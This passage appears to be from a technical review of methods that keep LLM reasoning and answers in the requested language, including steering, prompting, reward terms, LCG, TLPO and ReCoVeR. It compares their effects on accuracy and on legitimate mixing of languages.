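|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
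| Prompt | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With moderate steering, 92.5% of the validly formatted answers were correct, about the same as without any change. So most of the loss in accuracy came from format errors, unless those errors happened to fall on the hardest questions. Prompting caused few format errors but still lowered accuracy, so formatting cannot explain that loss.

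Harder problems give stronger evidence that language itself matters. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), forcing a model, without any training, to answer Chinese prompts only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 points. But on fill-in-the-blank questions like those in China's college entrance exam, Chinese-only answers were more accurate than mixed ones. According to the paper, the model is better at these problems in Chinese, probably because it saw most of them in Chinese during pretraining.

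Wang, Lange and colleagues found that the mix of languages in reasoning traces mirrors the mix in the models' internal representations. Forcing a model to reason in a single language may therefore disrupt how it works through a problem, even without a whole-response reward.

### Comparison with a language term in the reward

No study has compared these methods directly with a reward that scores both the answer and its language. Choo and colleagues tested GRPO with a reward that scored only the language. The closest comparison for LCG is with ORPO, which learns from whole responses. ORPO lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3% and Llama's from 46.1% to 43.2%, while LCG left both models' accuracy almost unchanged.

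| Method | Training needed | New languages | Mixed text that is correct | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language term in the reward | Reinforcement learning | Better after training on many languages | Depends on the check | From a slight gain to a loss of 14 points in mathematics |
| LCG | Small added network | One network for over 200 languages, but separates only scripts | Keeps most of it | −1.1 to +0.8 points |
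| Token boosting | None | Languages with a distinct script | Adaptive version allows confident switches | −0.2 to +1.8 ROUGE-1 |
| TLPO | Fine-tuning for each language | Tested only in training languages | Can allow English | −0.3 points on average with English allowed |
| ReCoVeR | None for the basic version | Needs parallel sentences | No exception for foreign words | −3.1 to +0.9 points in same-language answers |
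| LaCoMSA | Preference training | Tested only in training languages | No exception for foreign words | −0.9 to +1.6 points |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differ. Many of the reward experiments made a model change the language of long mathematical traces. LCG and TLPO mostly removed stray words, and 96.68% of responses were clean before TLPO training.

ReCoVeR has the best evidence on new languages. Llama's right-language rate for Korean answers rose from 90.3% to 99.7% with ReCoVeR+, although Korean was not in its training data. Accuracy carried over less reliably. On the Turkish part of the question test, Gemma answered 35.6% correctly with the basic version and 24.5% with the trained one. In the puzzle study described earlier, by contrast, accuracy transferred more easily than language control.

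The most direct evidence on text that correctly mixes languages comes from LCG, which allowed 86.7% of the English words that human reviewers had approved in Qwen3-8B's translations. But on sentences whose human translations sometimes contained Latin letters, LCG cut the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with such letters from 46.3% to 25.9%, below the 38.4% in the human translations. It may therefore remove some English words that belong there.

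A strict reward can tolerate much less language mixing. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) includes 1.5 times a similarity score, plus 1 point only if the text is in a single language. A translation that correctly keeps one English technical term could lose that point, and would then need a similarity score more than 0.67 higher to beat a version without the term.
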